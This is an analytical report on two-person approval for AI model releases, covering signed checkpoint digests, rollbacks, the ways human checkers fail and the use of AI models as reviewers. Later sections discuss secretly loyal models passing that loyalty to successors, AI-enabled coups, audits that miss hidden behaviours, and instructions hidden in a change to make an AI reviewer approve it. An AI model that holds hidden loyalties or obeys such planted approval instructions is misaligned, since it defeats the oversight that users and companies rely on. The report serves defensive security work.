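When a tester has only a vague unease about a merge, the checker could put it on hold, rather than reject it, while the tester and maker turn the impression into something they can measure. A company that rejected every merge someone disliked would release very little. For GPT-4o, the tester and maker might have given the old and new models a hundred bad business plans and counted how often each model praised the plans.

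## Checkpoint swaps: tying an approval to the exact file deployed

A checker can spend a week testing a fine-tune merge, and an engineer can then load a different checkpoint with one command. Users would get a model that nobody had reviewed, even though two people had honestly approved a release. The hosts of the Cloud Security Podcast by Google (2022) raised the same problem in ordinary software, asking how a company that has reviewed every change and secured its build systems knows that it is actually deploying the result.

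### How the wrong file gets through

Companies often record an approval in a chat message or a ticket. Suppose the ticket says "Approved: load assistant-latest on Monday". The name is a label that an engineer can point at another checkpoint on Sunday. Someone could also overwrite the file and keep its name, or copy the wrong file to some of the servers. The ticket would look the same in each case, and the software that loads the model doesn't check tickets.

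The weights can also be right while the system prompt, filters or other settings are wrong. The tokenizer, which converts text into the numeric codes that the model processes, is easy to overlook. With the wrong tokenizer, the model would receive garbled input.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard for protecting software between its authors and its users. Its documentation lists attacks in which users received something other than the reviewed software. At SolarWinds, an attacker broke into the build system and inserted malicious behaviour during each build. At Codecov, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded the software. In both cases, reviewers could have read all the source code without seeing the attack.

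Mihai Maruseac, who works at OpenAI and leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), described a similar attack on AI models in the OpenSSF podcast episode *Signing the Future* (2026). He said interns had sabotaged other interns' work by tampering with a checkpoint, so that training restarted from the damaged file and produced a less accurate model. He didn't name the company or give further details.

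### From a file to a digest

A digest ties an approval to a file's contents instead of its name. A common method, SHA-256, reduces a file of any size to 256 binary digits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single weight changes the digest. With about 10^77 possible digests, two different files will practically never share one by accident.

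The method also has to catch deliberate changes. If a company just added up all the weights, a dishonest engineer could raise one weight by 0.0003, lower another by the same amount and leave the total unchanged. Nobody knows how to alter a file in a way that leaves its SHA-256 hash unchanged.

A model usually consists of several files. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends a manifest, which is a list of all the files with a digest for each. A digest of the manifest then identifies the whole release. The list needs a fixed order and format, because otherwise two identical releases could have different digests. Here is a shortened, invented example:

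| Part of the release | Digest begins |
|---|---|
| Weights, file 1 of 100 | 41f0 |
| Tokenizer | c83a |
| System prompt | 7d15 |
| Other settings, including filters | e962 |
| **Whole manifest** | **9c41** |

Computing a separate digest for each file saves time. At one gigabyte per second, a single digest for a terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes, but 100 computers working on one file each need ten seconds. Separate digests also show the checker which files changed. If an engineer edits only the system prompt, the digests of the weights stay the same, so the checker can see that the weights haven't changed.

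The manifest protects only what it lists. If a company lists the weights but leaves out the system prompt or filter settings, it has approved only part of the product that users receive.

### Two signatures and a server that refuses

The maker and checker then approve the manifest by digitally signing a short statement, each with a private key that nobody else should be able to use. The statement should contain the manifest's digest, the service the manifest is for and an expiry date. Anyone with the matching public key can check which key signed which digest.

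The checker has to get the digest from the files he tested. If he copies it from the maker's ticket, a dishonest maker could give him one checkpoint to test and the digest of another to sign. The testing software can prevent this by computing the digest from the files it loads and including it in the test report.

Just before a server loads the model into memory, it should recompute the digests and check that they match a manifest signed by two authorised people. The server should refuse to load the model if they don't match or if there is a file that the manifest doesn't list. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking as close as possible to the moment of use, because someone could replace a file after an earlier check.

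Changing the list of authorised signers, or the software that checks it, should take two people, just as changing the model does. Otherwise an engineer could add a second key of his own, approve his own release and then remove the key, much as a bank's funds supervisor could briefly turn off verification to send a payment.

Each server should also record which digest it loaded and when. If 10 of 2,000 equally busy servers still have the old release after a swap, about 1 request in 200 will go to the wrong version. Operators can use these records to find the servers that need fixing, and investigators can use them to match a bad answer to the release that produced it.

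### One swap

At the company that improved its coding assistant's database queries, the maker wants to replace the current release, 2f8a, with 9c41. The checker runs his tests on Monday morning, sees 9c41 on the test report and signs. The maker signs too.

That afternoon, another engineer notices that the new weights take up too much memory. He resaves them with fewer digits per weight, a common step called quantisation, and keeps the file names. The ticket is still marked "approved", but the manifest's digest is now b7d0, so the first server does not load the release.

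The checker hasn't tested the compact version, though it may behave almost identically and nobody has done anything malicious. The company could go back to the original files, but it chooses to have him repeat the tests on the compact ones, and they go well. Both people sign b7d0, and the servers load it on Tuesday morning, a few at a time.

### A rollback at night

At 2:40 on Thursday morning, the assistant starts deleting database records that users asked it only to read. The only engineer on duty wants to restore checkpoint 2f8a, which two people approved in the spring and which worked well until Tuesday.

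The signatures on 2f8a still match its files, but the company must decide whether one person may restore it. It can settle this in advance. When the maker and checker approve b7d0, they also sign a statement that 2f8a may replace it within the next 30 days. The engineer can then act alone at night because two people have already agreed to that swap. The record will show her name, the time and the digest.

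Permission to restore any old release would be much riskier. A company that approves 40 releases a year would have 80 to choose from after two years. A dishonest employee, or someone with her password, could pick one with a serious flaw that later releases had fixed. Expiry dates and a list of withdrawn releases reduce this risk. If 2f8a were on that list, the engineer would have to wake a colleague or use the emergency override.

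Changes to settings complicate a rollback. Suppose the company tightened a filter on Wednesday. Restoring everything in 2f8a would loosen the filter again, while combining the old weights with the new filter would create a release that nobody had tested. The maker and checker can avoid this choice by testing and signing a new fallback whenever they change the filter. This adds work to every filter change, but it is easier than assessing an untested combination in the middle of the night.

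Approval may not be the slowest part of a rollback. After OpenAI decided to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, doing so took about 24 hours.

### What the signatures prove

If the checks work, they prove that the servers loaded the exact release that two people's keys approved, but not that the release is good. That has to be judged from the tests and training data. With this system in place in April 2025, OpenAI's servers would still have loaded the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI had approved it. The Coalition for Secure AI also warns that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

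The coalition also suggests signing claims about a model, such as its score on a test. The signature shows who reported the score, but not whether the score is correct. If it turns out to be false, others know whose claims to trust less.

Stolen keys are another weakness. An intruder who controls both signers' computers may be able to supply both approvals, as the intruders at Bangladesh Bank did. OpenSSF recommends a service called Sigstore, so that signers don't have to keep long-term keys. According to the project page for *model-signing 1.1.1*, OpenSSF's signing software, signatures go into a public log that nobody can edit, so signers can look for ones they didn't make. This helps expose misuse, but perhaps only after a server has loaded the model.

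### Google's check before software starts

Google (2019) described how it enforces a similar rule for its own software. An updated version, *Binary Authorization for Borg*, describes the practice as of May 2024. Borg is the system that runs programs in Google's data centres. Most code changes need approval from at least one engineer other than the author. An isolated build system then turns the code into a program and signs a certificate that lists the program's digest and sources.

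When someone tries to start the program, Borg checks it against a policy for that service. If the program fails the check, it doesn't start, even if the person has permission to run the service. Start-up settings go through the same review as code, which prevents someone from running an approved program with unapproved settings. Policy changes also require review.

Google repeats the check at least once a day and notifies the service's owners if a running program no longer complies. In an emergency, an engineer can bypass the block but must give a reason. The system then alerts the service's owners and Google's central security team, and keeps a reference to a snapshot of the code.

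Google runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on Borg, so its experience is good evidence that a large company can enforce such a rule, but it is much weaker evidence about AI models. Google allows looser policies for services that don't handle sensitive data. It also says that "iterative development of machine learning code" does not lend itself well to human review before deployment, and that it uses alternative controls there, which it doesn't describe. Its account of Borg doesn't establish that Google requires two people for a checkpoint swap, though it may well do so.

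The online shopping company Shopify also blocks software that lacks the required signatures. Its signing service adds them after running security checks, so a signature can mean that the software passed an automated test, not that a second person reviewed it. A company that copies this design still has to decide what a signature means.

### Standards for reviewing and signing

SLSA (2025) released version 1.2 of its standard in November 2025, with new requirements for how organisations write and review source code. At the highest level, Level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, which is a version of the code that the organisation has chosen to guard. SLSA's *Source* sets conditions on this review that would be useful for checkpoints as well:

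- **Final version.** If the maker changes something during the review, the reviewers must approve that change too.
- **One context.** Approval in one place doesn't carry over to another. A company could apply this by requiring a new review before it moves a checkpoint from an internal trial to the public.
- **Informed review.** Reviewers must see clearly what the change would do. The tools have to display changes to plain text in readable form, but SLSA only recommends something similar for other formats.

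The last condition is hard to meet for weights, which no reviewer can read.

SLSA also calls for organisations to show that they have enforced a control continuously. If an administrator turns review off for ten minutes and someone makes a change, the organisation has to restart the period of continuous enforcement from a new version. This would expose a temporary gap that an examiner checking only the current settings would miss. However, an organisation may exempt trusted automated programs from two-person review, but only if no one person can control what those programs do.

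*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format that puts a model's weights, configuration files and tokenizer under one signature. The signing software reached version 1.0 in April 2025 and 1.1 around October. In July 2026, OpenSSF was preparing version 1.2 and planning a version 2 that would combine many signed claims about a model in one file. One unsolved problem was that someone could delete an inconvenient claim if each claim had its own line.

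Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. These signatures mainly help people who download a model confirm that the file came from NVIDIA. They don't necessarily mean that two people approved it, because the format requires only one signature. A company that wants a two-person rule has to add its own requirement that two particular people sign.

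### Copying weights and replacing them

A control that works well against theft of a company's weights may do nothing against a swap. A thief has to read the file and get it out of the building or network, while someone who wants to change what users receive has to alter the file or make the servers load another one.

Limits on outgoing data help staff catch theft of a model's weights, but not checkpoint swaps. If a company allows only 10 megabytes per second to leave a protected network, copying out a terabyte of weights takes nearly 28 hours, which gives staff time to notice. An employee who swaps in a checkpoint that is already on the network sends nothing out. Signatures don't prevent theft, because a thief can run a stolen model without checking its signature.

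Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for "two-party control" over all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy leading AI models, which is broad enough to cover both copying a model and replacing it. Nobody would have permanent access to critical production systems. An employee who needed access would ask a co-worker to grant it for a limited period and give a business reason. Anthropic said it was implementing such controls.

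But a co-worker who approves access doesn't necessarily approve what the employee does with it. If he grants two hours of access to repair a server, he hasn't reviewed any checkpoint the employee loads in that time, so a company would still need the signed digest.

Anthropic also recommended SLSA, arguing that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical" to building and deploying software. The comparison is reasonable for tracking files but less convincing for review, because a second engineer can read source code but not weights.

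The security standard in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) has a narrower purpose and is meant to stop people from stealing model weights. Its measures include two-party authorisation, limits on outgoing data and formal procedures for making changes. In an accompanying announcement, Anthropic specified that the two-party authorisation was for access to model weights. Although preventing swaps was not the standard's stated aim, this authorisation could also make a swap harder, especially if it covers writing files as well as reading them.

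The policy behind the standard also put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope, in a passage quoted in the post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Sophisticated insiders were employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. These employees are best placed to replace a checkpoint.

Anthropic has since revised its policy several times, reaching version 3.3 in May 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that version 3.0 turned one demanding standard, Security Level 4 from RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, into a recommendation for the whole industry. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower its existing protections.

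In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic defines its current security goal as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. This covers altering or replacing weights as well as stealing them, but the goal does not specify who must approve a swap.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* states that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's original policy. This is a competitor's description of their general approach, and it doesn't establish that either company requires two people to approve a checkpoint swap.

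Even after a server has checked its files, someone who controls it could alter the model in memory. To address this, Anthropic built a prototype on its live service that checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. As part of this work, it began signing all its internal traffic in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The signatures have caught one fault, which Anthropic describes as extremely rare and benign. This suggests that signing can detect accidental errors, but it is weak evidence of how well the prototype would catch a deliberate swap.

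## What makes the second person an independent check

Two valid signatures on a checkpoint show that two people's keys were used to approve it, but not that the second person would have refused a bad checkpoint. Most of the nuclear, banking and AI failures formally involved a second person, but something kept that person from noticing or stopping the problem.

### How the second person failed

| Type of failure | Case | Remedy tried | Result |
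|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Missile officers at Malmstrom shared test answers or kept quiet about it | The Air Force removed nine commanders and disciplined most of the officers | Unknown, since it depends on whether officers would now report each other |
| Deference to rank | Back-office staff at Barings in Singapore worked for Leeson, whose trades they recorded | Auditors recommended separating the two jobs | Barings never did it |
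| Shared mistake | Citibank's three reviewers all misunderstood the same field | Citibank sued, and lenders rewrote their contracts | Makes it easier to recover the money but doesn't prevent the error |
| Absence | Missile officers slept on duty | The Air Force took the enabling code out of the launch centres | Stopped crews from launching without orders, but not from tampering |
| Impersonation | Intruders used the credentials of Bangladesh Bank's staff | SWIFT required stronger logins and separate roles | Unclear, since banks at first certified their own compliance |
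| Bypass | Someone changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 without review | xAI promised compulsory review | No later unauthorised edit is known, but a software update brought in bad instructions that July |
| No power over the person deciding | Launch officers cannot question a president's valid order | Two officials informally asked to be consulted under Nixon, and reformers proposed laws | The informal check had no legal force, and the president still decides alone |

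Punjab National Bank could go in the row for collusion, deference or impersonation, depending on which account of its two employees is correct.

Taking away the enabling code has the clearest result, because a crew without it could not launch however its members behaved. Remedies that rely on people behaving better are harder to judge, since undiscovered bad behaviour looks much like good behaviour. The table also can't show how often second people fail, because these cases are well known for having gone wrong, and a checker who stops a bad payment rarely makes the news.

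### Pressure from equals

A checker may see a fault and still approve the change because everyone else seems happy with it. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, measured this kind of pressure with a task so easy that people working alone got it wrong less than 1% of the time. Groups of seven to nine male students looked at a line and said aloud which of three others was the same length. In each group, all but one of the students were secretly working with Asch, and these students all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds.

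The 123 students Asch tested this way went along with the group in 36.8% of those rounds. About a quarter never did, while a few did nearly every time. Some of those who gave in decided they must be wrong, while others suspected the group was mistaken but followed it anyway.

Students gave the wrong answer 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger groups had little further effect. This is fairly encouraging for a two-person rule, because a checker who disagrees with one maker of equal rank faces only one opponent. But the checker faces a majority if five members of a product team have already written in a shared chat that they want the release on Monday.

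Asch also tried giving the student one ally, who answered correctly. Errors fell to a quarter of their previous level, or roughly 9%. The student's errors also fell to 9% when another person disagreed with the group by choosing a line that was more obviously wrong than the group's.

In another version, the ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. Students then gave in about as often as those who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally left the room instead. So a checker could be more likely to give in when a colleague objects and then backs down than when the colleague leaves. A company might get more from two checkers than from one, as long as each records a verdict before seeing the other's.

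Later researchers have found similar effects. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, recruited 210 people at the University of Bern and placed each in a group with five confederates. The error rate was 33%, or 25% among participants who earned money for correct answers. On political questions, 38% of answers conformed to the group's. Franzen and Mader also cite an analysis of 44 close replications that found an average error rate of 25%, somewhat lower than Asch's.

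Reviewing an AI model differs greatly from comparing lines among strangers, and most of the people in these experiments were students with little at stake. A professional reviewer may feel more responsible for the answer, but the answer is also less obvious. In a small experiment by Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader describe, paying for correct answers roughly halved conformity on easy tasks but increased it on difficult ones. If reviewers behave the same way, higher stakes would help a checker reject a plainly improper system prompt, but could make the checker more likely to follow the group on ambiguous test results.

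Whose opinion the checker hears may also matter. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 experiment in which 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina conformed more when the majority came from their own group. This is a modest reason to choose a checker from outside the maker's team.

### An order by telephone

Rank puts a different kind of pressure on the second person. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published a study of 22 nurses on evening shifts in two American hospitals. A stranger telephoned each nurse, said he was a doctor and told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He promised to sign the order when he arrived. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules did not allow nurses to take such orders by telephone.

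Twenty-one of the 22 nurses were on their way to give the drug, which was really a harmless sugar, when an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would not have given the drug. So a company can't learn much about its checkers by asking whether they would refuse an improper order.

Each nurse was in effect checking the doctor's order, and the label had all the information she needed. But about half of those who obeyed said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the problem with the dose, perhaps because they assumed a doctor would already have thought about it. Others noticed the problem and went ahead anyway.

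Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got a very different result in 1977, when only two of 18 nurses were ready to give an excessive dose that a doctor had ordered. The drug was Valium, which the nurses knew well, and they were free to talk to colleagues. Both conditions differed from Hofling's, so we can't tell which mattered more, and attitudes to doctors may also have changed between the studies. Both studies were small, but the second suggests that deference is much weaker when people understand the danger and can ask someone else.

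Suppose an engineer on night duty gets a call from someone who says he is a vice-president and wants her to approve a prompt edit immediately. She needs a way to confirm who is calling, as a bank does when it calls a customer back on a number it already has. She should also be able to reach a colleague who understands the edit.

### XZ Utils: pressure to share control

XZ Utils is free compression software that many Linux systems include. For years a volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. In 2022, other accounts complained that Collin was working too slowly and pressed him to share control of the project. Collin said long-term mental health problems were among the things limiting his work. He gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the right to publish releases.

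In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions of XZ Utils with a hidden back door. It would have let someone with a secret key run commands on affected servers through their remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer, traced the delay to XZ Utils and announced the back door on 29 March. Most of the widely used Linux distributions had not yet adopted the compromised versions. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, and many investigators suspect that the accounts that complained about Collin were part of the same operation.

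XZ Utils went from one trusted maintainer to two, which made it less safe because either could publish a release alone. Adding someone with full access gives an attacker another way in. A two-person rule would have required Lasse Collin and Jia Tan to agree on each release.

Even then, Collin would have needed to look in the right place. A script that activated the back door was in the packaged release but not in the public source code, and other parts were hidden in what looked like test files. He also had too little time already, and he would have been reviewing the work of someone who had helped him for two years.

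### Five conditions for a real check

The checker must be able to detect the fault, which requires evidence as well as skill, because even an expert can approve the wrong change if all his information comes from the maker or from a belief they share. A company can measure this ability by planting faulty changes among real ones, with a separate block to keep them from reaching users. A checker who misses 30% of such faults has only about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of catching ten in a row, so a perfect score on ten is fairly good evidence of competence, but only for faults as subtle as those ten.

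The maker must not choose the checker, because he could pick the most lenient colleague. Random assignment prevents this, but the system also has to record refusals, or the maker could withdraw a refused request and resubmit it until he gets a different checker. If only three people understand a particular kind of training, random assignment helps little, and the company may have to teach it to someone from another team.

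A separate reporting line for the checker keeps the maker's manager from deciding the checker's pay and promotion. Separating the front and back offices at Barings would have achieved little if both had still reported to Leeson. The checker's manager also should not have a bonus that depends on releasing the change on time.

The second person must be able to stop a change by refusing it, without damaging their career. After the Air Force forced out Harold Hering for asking about the president's sanity, other officers had reason to keep similar questions to themselves. A written promise that staff may refuse is easy to make, so a company should also check what happens when someone does.

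Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of requests are bad and a good checker catches 90% of them. He would refuse 1.8% of requests, and the chance that he would refuse none of 200 is

(1 − 0.018)^200 ≈ 0.026.

A checker with 200 approvals and no refusals may be approving everything. There could also be an innocent explanation, such as makers withdrawing bad requests after he speaks to them informally. A quota of refusals would be a mistake, because he could meet it by rejecting harmless changes.

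The maker and checker must also have separate credentials, on separate devices where possible. Bangladesh Bank's software separated the roles, but intruders could use the credentials for all of them. Recovery procedures can undo this separation too. If one help-desk employee can reset both passwords, an attacker needs to deceive only that employee.

Meeting some of these conditions doesn't make up for missing another. The officers at Malmstrom knew their work and couldn't easily impersonate each other, but for two years none of them reported the cheating. Competence and independence can also conflict, because the people who best understand a fine-tune merge are often the ones who helped make it. The Air Force faces a similar conflict, and it bars people who know in detail how to defeat a weapon's safeguards from two-person teams. An AI company might let the maker's colleagues explain a merge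 to the checker but not approve it.

### When the maker runs the company

Several of these conditions fail if the head of the company wants the change. He can appoint the checker, set the checker's pay or dismiss him, or get a manager to do so. Separate credentials don't help much either, because he can tell one engineer to make the change and another to approve it without logging in himself.

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as someone who abuses an organisation's trust in a way that could cause harm, and notes that insiders may have authority over others. This definition can include a chief executive, but ordinary security procedures are mostly designed for employees who act against the company's wishes, and they work poorly when everyone treats one person's wishes as the company's.

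*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a much graver danger. Someone who wants to seize power has traditionally needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other workers, who could stop the attempt if enough of them refused. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader would need obedient systems instead of their cooperation, and the head of a leading AI company would be well placed to get such systems.

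An AI system could be loyal to a leader openly or in secret. A secretly loyal model could appear to serve all its users equally but act for one person when it mattered. If the company used that model to help build later ones, the model could pass its loyalty on to them. Governments and armies might then adopt the later models without knowing about the loyalty.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument, warning that when a company uses highly capable models only internally, power could accumulate without anyone outside detecting it. The public noticed the changes to Grok because people could see its answers, but they would not see the answers of an internal model.

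The danger of a coup depends on whether AI will be able to replace many people in government and the armed forces, which is uncertain. Hidden loyalties are easier to test. Sheshadri and colleagues prepared models with hidden behaviours for their audits, including some with a secret loyalty to a country, and their AI auditor often failed to identify a model's hidden behaviour. These were experimental models, so the result doesn't establish that any company has built a model secretly loyal to its leader, but it suggests that a checker could miss one.

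A serious objection to giving someone a veto over the head of a company is that owners may legitimately decide what their product does, just as a newspaper's owner may choose its political position. If they want a chatbot to be blunt or conservative, an engineer who dislikes this has no better claim to decide. A general veto would transfer control from the people legally responsible for the company to employees whom nobody elected or appointed to set policy. Defenders of the president's sole authority make a similar point about launch officers, although a president, unlike a chief executive, has an electoral mandate.

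This is a good argument against letting the checker decide whether a policy is wise, but it doesn't justify hidden changes. The checker could have the narrower job of confirming that the change matches the company's published policy and that the record describes it accurately. For example, if the owner announced that the chatbot would favour lower taxes, the checker would have to accept an edit that made it do so. But he could refuse an edit that secretly protected the owner from criticism while the company advertised the chatbot as impartial.

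The narrower job would not stop an owner from publishing a harmful policy and then following it. Customers, courts and regulators would at least know about the policy and could respond. Some changes, such as making a model help its owner break the law, might be unacceptable even when public, and the company could rule these out in advance.

### A director or an outsider as the second person

A director is a more plausible check on a chief executive than an employee is, because the board can usually dismiss the chief executive. But if one person controls the company, that person may also choose the directors. Most directors work part-time and could not evaluate a fine-tune merge without help.

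Legal power may not be enough either. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days to a company with a largely new board. Whether or not the employees were right to support him, the case shows that a board can struggle to enforce a decision against a leader whom staff and investors want to keep.

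Stix and colleagues recommend that companies set up an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. These would supervise decisions about internal models and enforce the company's policies through technical monitoring and human review. Combining technical staff with a board could make up for directors' lack of expertise. Both bodies' independence would still depend on who can appoint and remove their members. If the chief executive could do either, the members would have the same weakness as any other checker who works for him.

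An outsider, such as an auditor or a retired judge, could be more independent, but he might know little about AI, and the company would have to trust him with its secrets. He might also hesitate to refuse a change if the company chose him, paid him and could replace him next year. Barings had outside auditors, and a court later found one of its audit firms negligent. A government official would not depend on the company for pay, but a government may want a model to favour its leaders. Giving an official a veto could let the government put pressure on the company.

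If an outsider held one of the two keys that approve a checkpoint, the head of the company could still order engineers to remove the check from the servers. To detect and report this, the outsider would need to get the servers' records directly rather than through management, and be free to take a discrepancy to the full board or a regulator. The outsider couldn't stop a determined leader with enough obedient engineers, but the leader would find it harder to act in secret.

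A director or outsider could review only a few requests. They would be most useful when the head of the company has a personal interest in a change, such as one that alters how a model discusses him or gives him powers over it that other users lack. Someone other than him has to identify these requests, because a leader who wanted to avoid review could call them routine. The ordinary checker could flag them, or software could send the outsider a sample of requests that nobody in the company had chosen.

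### An AI model as the checker

An AI checker could read all 100,000 examples in a fine-tuning dataset and work at any hour, and it would have no promotion at stake. This would remove several reasons human checkers approve bad changes. But employees control the checker's instructions and weights. A maker who can edit its system prompt has, in effect, chosen his own checker, and the head of the company could have the prompt edited too. So a team other than the maker's should run the AI checker, and changing it should also take two people.

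The model might misbehave as well. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* recommends that the US government treat models with access to sensitive systems as potential insiders, test them before use and monitor them continuously. The same precautions would make sense for a model that can approve changes to other models. Apollo Research acknowledges that models that sabotage or deceive in artificial tests won't necessarily do so in practice.

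The AI checker also needs to be competent, because a second model can make the work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 116 programming problems. One model wrote a solution, then either the same model or the other reviewed it and submitted a final version. The reviewer could not run the code.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
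|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Each percentage is the share of problems that the final program solved. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's work, it fixed 26 failed solutions and broke 5 that had worked. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it fixed 3 and broke 13. Review by Claude, the stronger programmer, therefore improved the results, while review by GPT-5.5 made them worse. A checker who can only accept or refuse a change could not break a correct solution by editing it, but could still delay it by refusing.

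GPT-5.5 also improved its own solutions considerably, so a model's review of its own work can be worthwhile, but it doesn't count as a check by a second person. If an engineer asks a model to write a new safety filter and then to approve it, a fault in the model could affect both steps.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) examined what a different model adds to a review. It used 30 pieces of code and text, reportedly written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one with a review by another developer's model raised this to 56.7%.

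The improvement may have come from the outside model's ability rather than its independence, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by that model. A lightweight model from another company was no better than the original model. Starting a fresh session, so that the reviewer couldn't see the conversation that produced the work, made no significant difference by itself. The mixed pair still missed more than two-fifths of the errors. These figures are tentative because Song worked alone, excluded one set of results whose origin was uncertain, and could not verify the other same-model records against raw output.

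### Different models, similar errors

Using models from different developers as independent checks works well only if their mistakes differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

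Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. This happens because a grader that would give a wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct when another model gives it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

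*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which of two answers was better in 400 pairs, and agreed with the reference choice 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

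To see what this costs, suppose that two models each err in 8% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would err in 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, the figure is

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048.

Both models would be wrong in 4.8% of cases. The second model would eliminate 40% of the first one's errors, whereas an independent model would eliminate 92%. By Hossain and colleagues' measure, the three models together provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

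Adding weaker models made the group more independent but not necessarily more accurate. Six leading models counted as about 1.9 independent judges, and adding five smaller models raised this to 3.8. But a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than a vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (93.3%).

These experiments mostly used exam questions and comparisons of answers, so they don't show how often two models would both miss a dangerous fine-tune merge. Some of the shared "errors" may also come from doubtful reference answers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different, cheaper kind of AI judge. The paper did not establish whether disagreement among the human raters was partly responsible.

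*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents supersede human inspection of code, but warns that a model may overlook the kind of security flaw that its own family of models tends to write. It also notes that an unsure human reviewer will typically say so, while a model may silently approve. It proposes using several agents, perhaps based on different models, and requiring them all to agree. This rule lets one good reviewer stop a change, but it doesn't help with faults that all the models miss.

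A dishonest maker could also hide instructions in a change, telling the AI reviewer to approve it. *The End of Code Review* recommends treating this as a major threat. System prompt edits are particularly hard to review because they consist of instructions, which the reviewing model has to assess without following. Adding more reviewers will not help if they are all vulnerable to the same trick.

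An AI reviewer is more useful for finding specific problems than for casting the deciding vote. If it flags an example in the training data, a human checker can open the example and judge it for himself. If it reports only that it found nothing wrong, he has little to examine and may take less care than he would have without it. He could avoid this by recording his own view before looking at what the AI reviewer found.

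## Which model changes should need two people

A checker who reruns tests, samples training data and records an independent verdict can handle only a few model changes a week. If a company sends him every change, he will have to skim most of them, so the company needs a way to decide which changes require a second person.

Security guidance largely leaves organisations to decide which changes need two people. A NIST control reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* calls for two qualified people to approve and implement changes, but only to components the organisation selects. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of a book by Google engineers, advises companies to classify access by the damage it could do instead of protecting everything equally.

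### Five tests for a change

**How many users does it reach?** This test comes from banking, where the amount of a payment determines who has to approve it. A trial with 200 volunteers is like a small payment, because both limit the damage if something goes wrong. The number of users is an imperfect measure, though, because a change that affects one hospital may matter more than one that affects a million people asking for recipes.

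**How soon would someone notice harm?** This test comes from nuclear practice, where skilled tampering may leave no trace. Users noticed within hours that Grok kept bringing up South Africa, but the faults in Claude Code took weeks to track down. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and at first neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

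**How quickly and fully can the company undo it?** Banks take more care over a wire transfer they can't cancel than over a ledger entry they can correct. Restoring an old prompt is much quicker than restoring old weights, but neither helps a user who has already acted on a bad answer.

**Can a reviewer understand the change?** Nuclear rules require each member of a two-person team to be able to detect an incorrect act. Nobody can detect a bad change to a model's weights by reading them, so such a change also needs tests that someone other than its maker chooses and runs.

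**How often do such changes occur?** Banks let clerks handle small payments because there are too many for senior staff to review. A frequent model change is no safer than a rare one, but reviewing every instance takes more work and makes the checker more likely to skim.

The first three tests can be combined into a rough estimate of the damage:

bad answers = answers per hour × share affected × (hours to notice + hours to undo).

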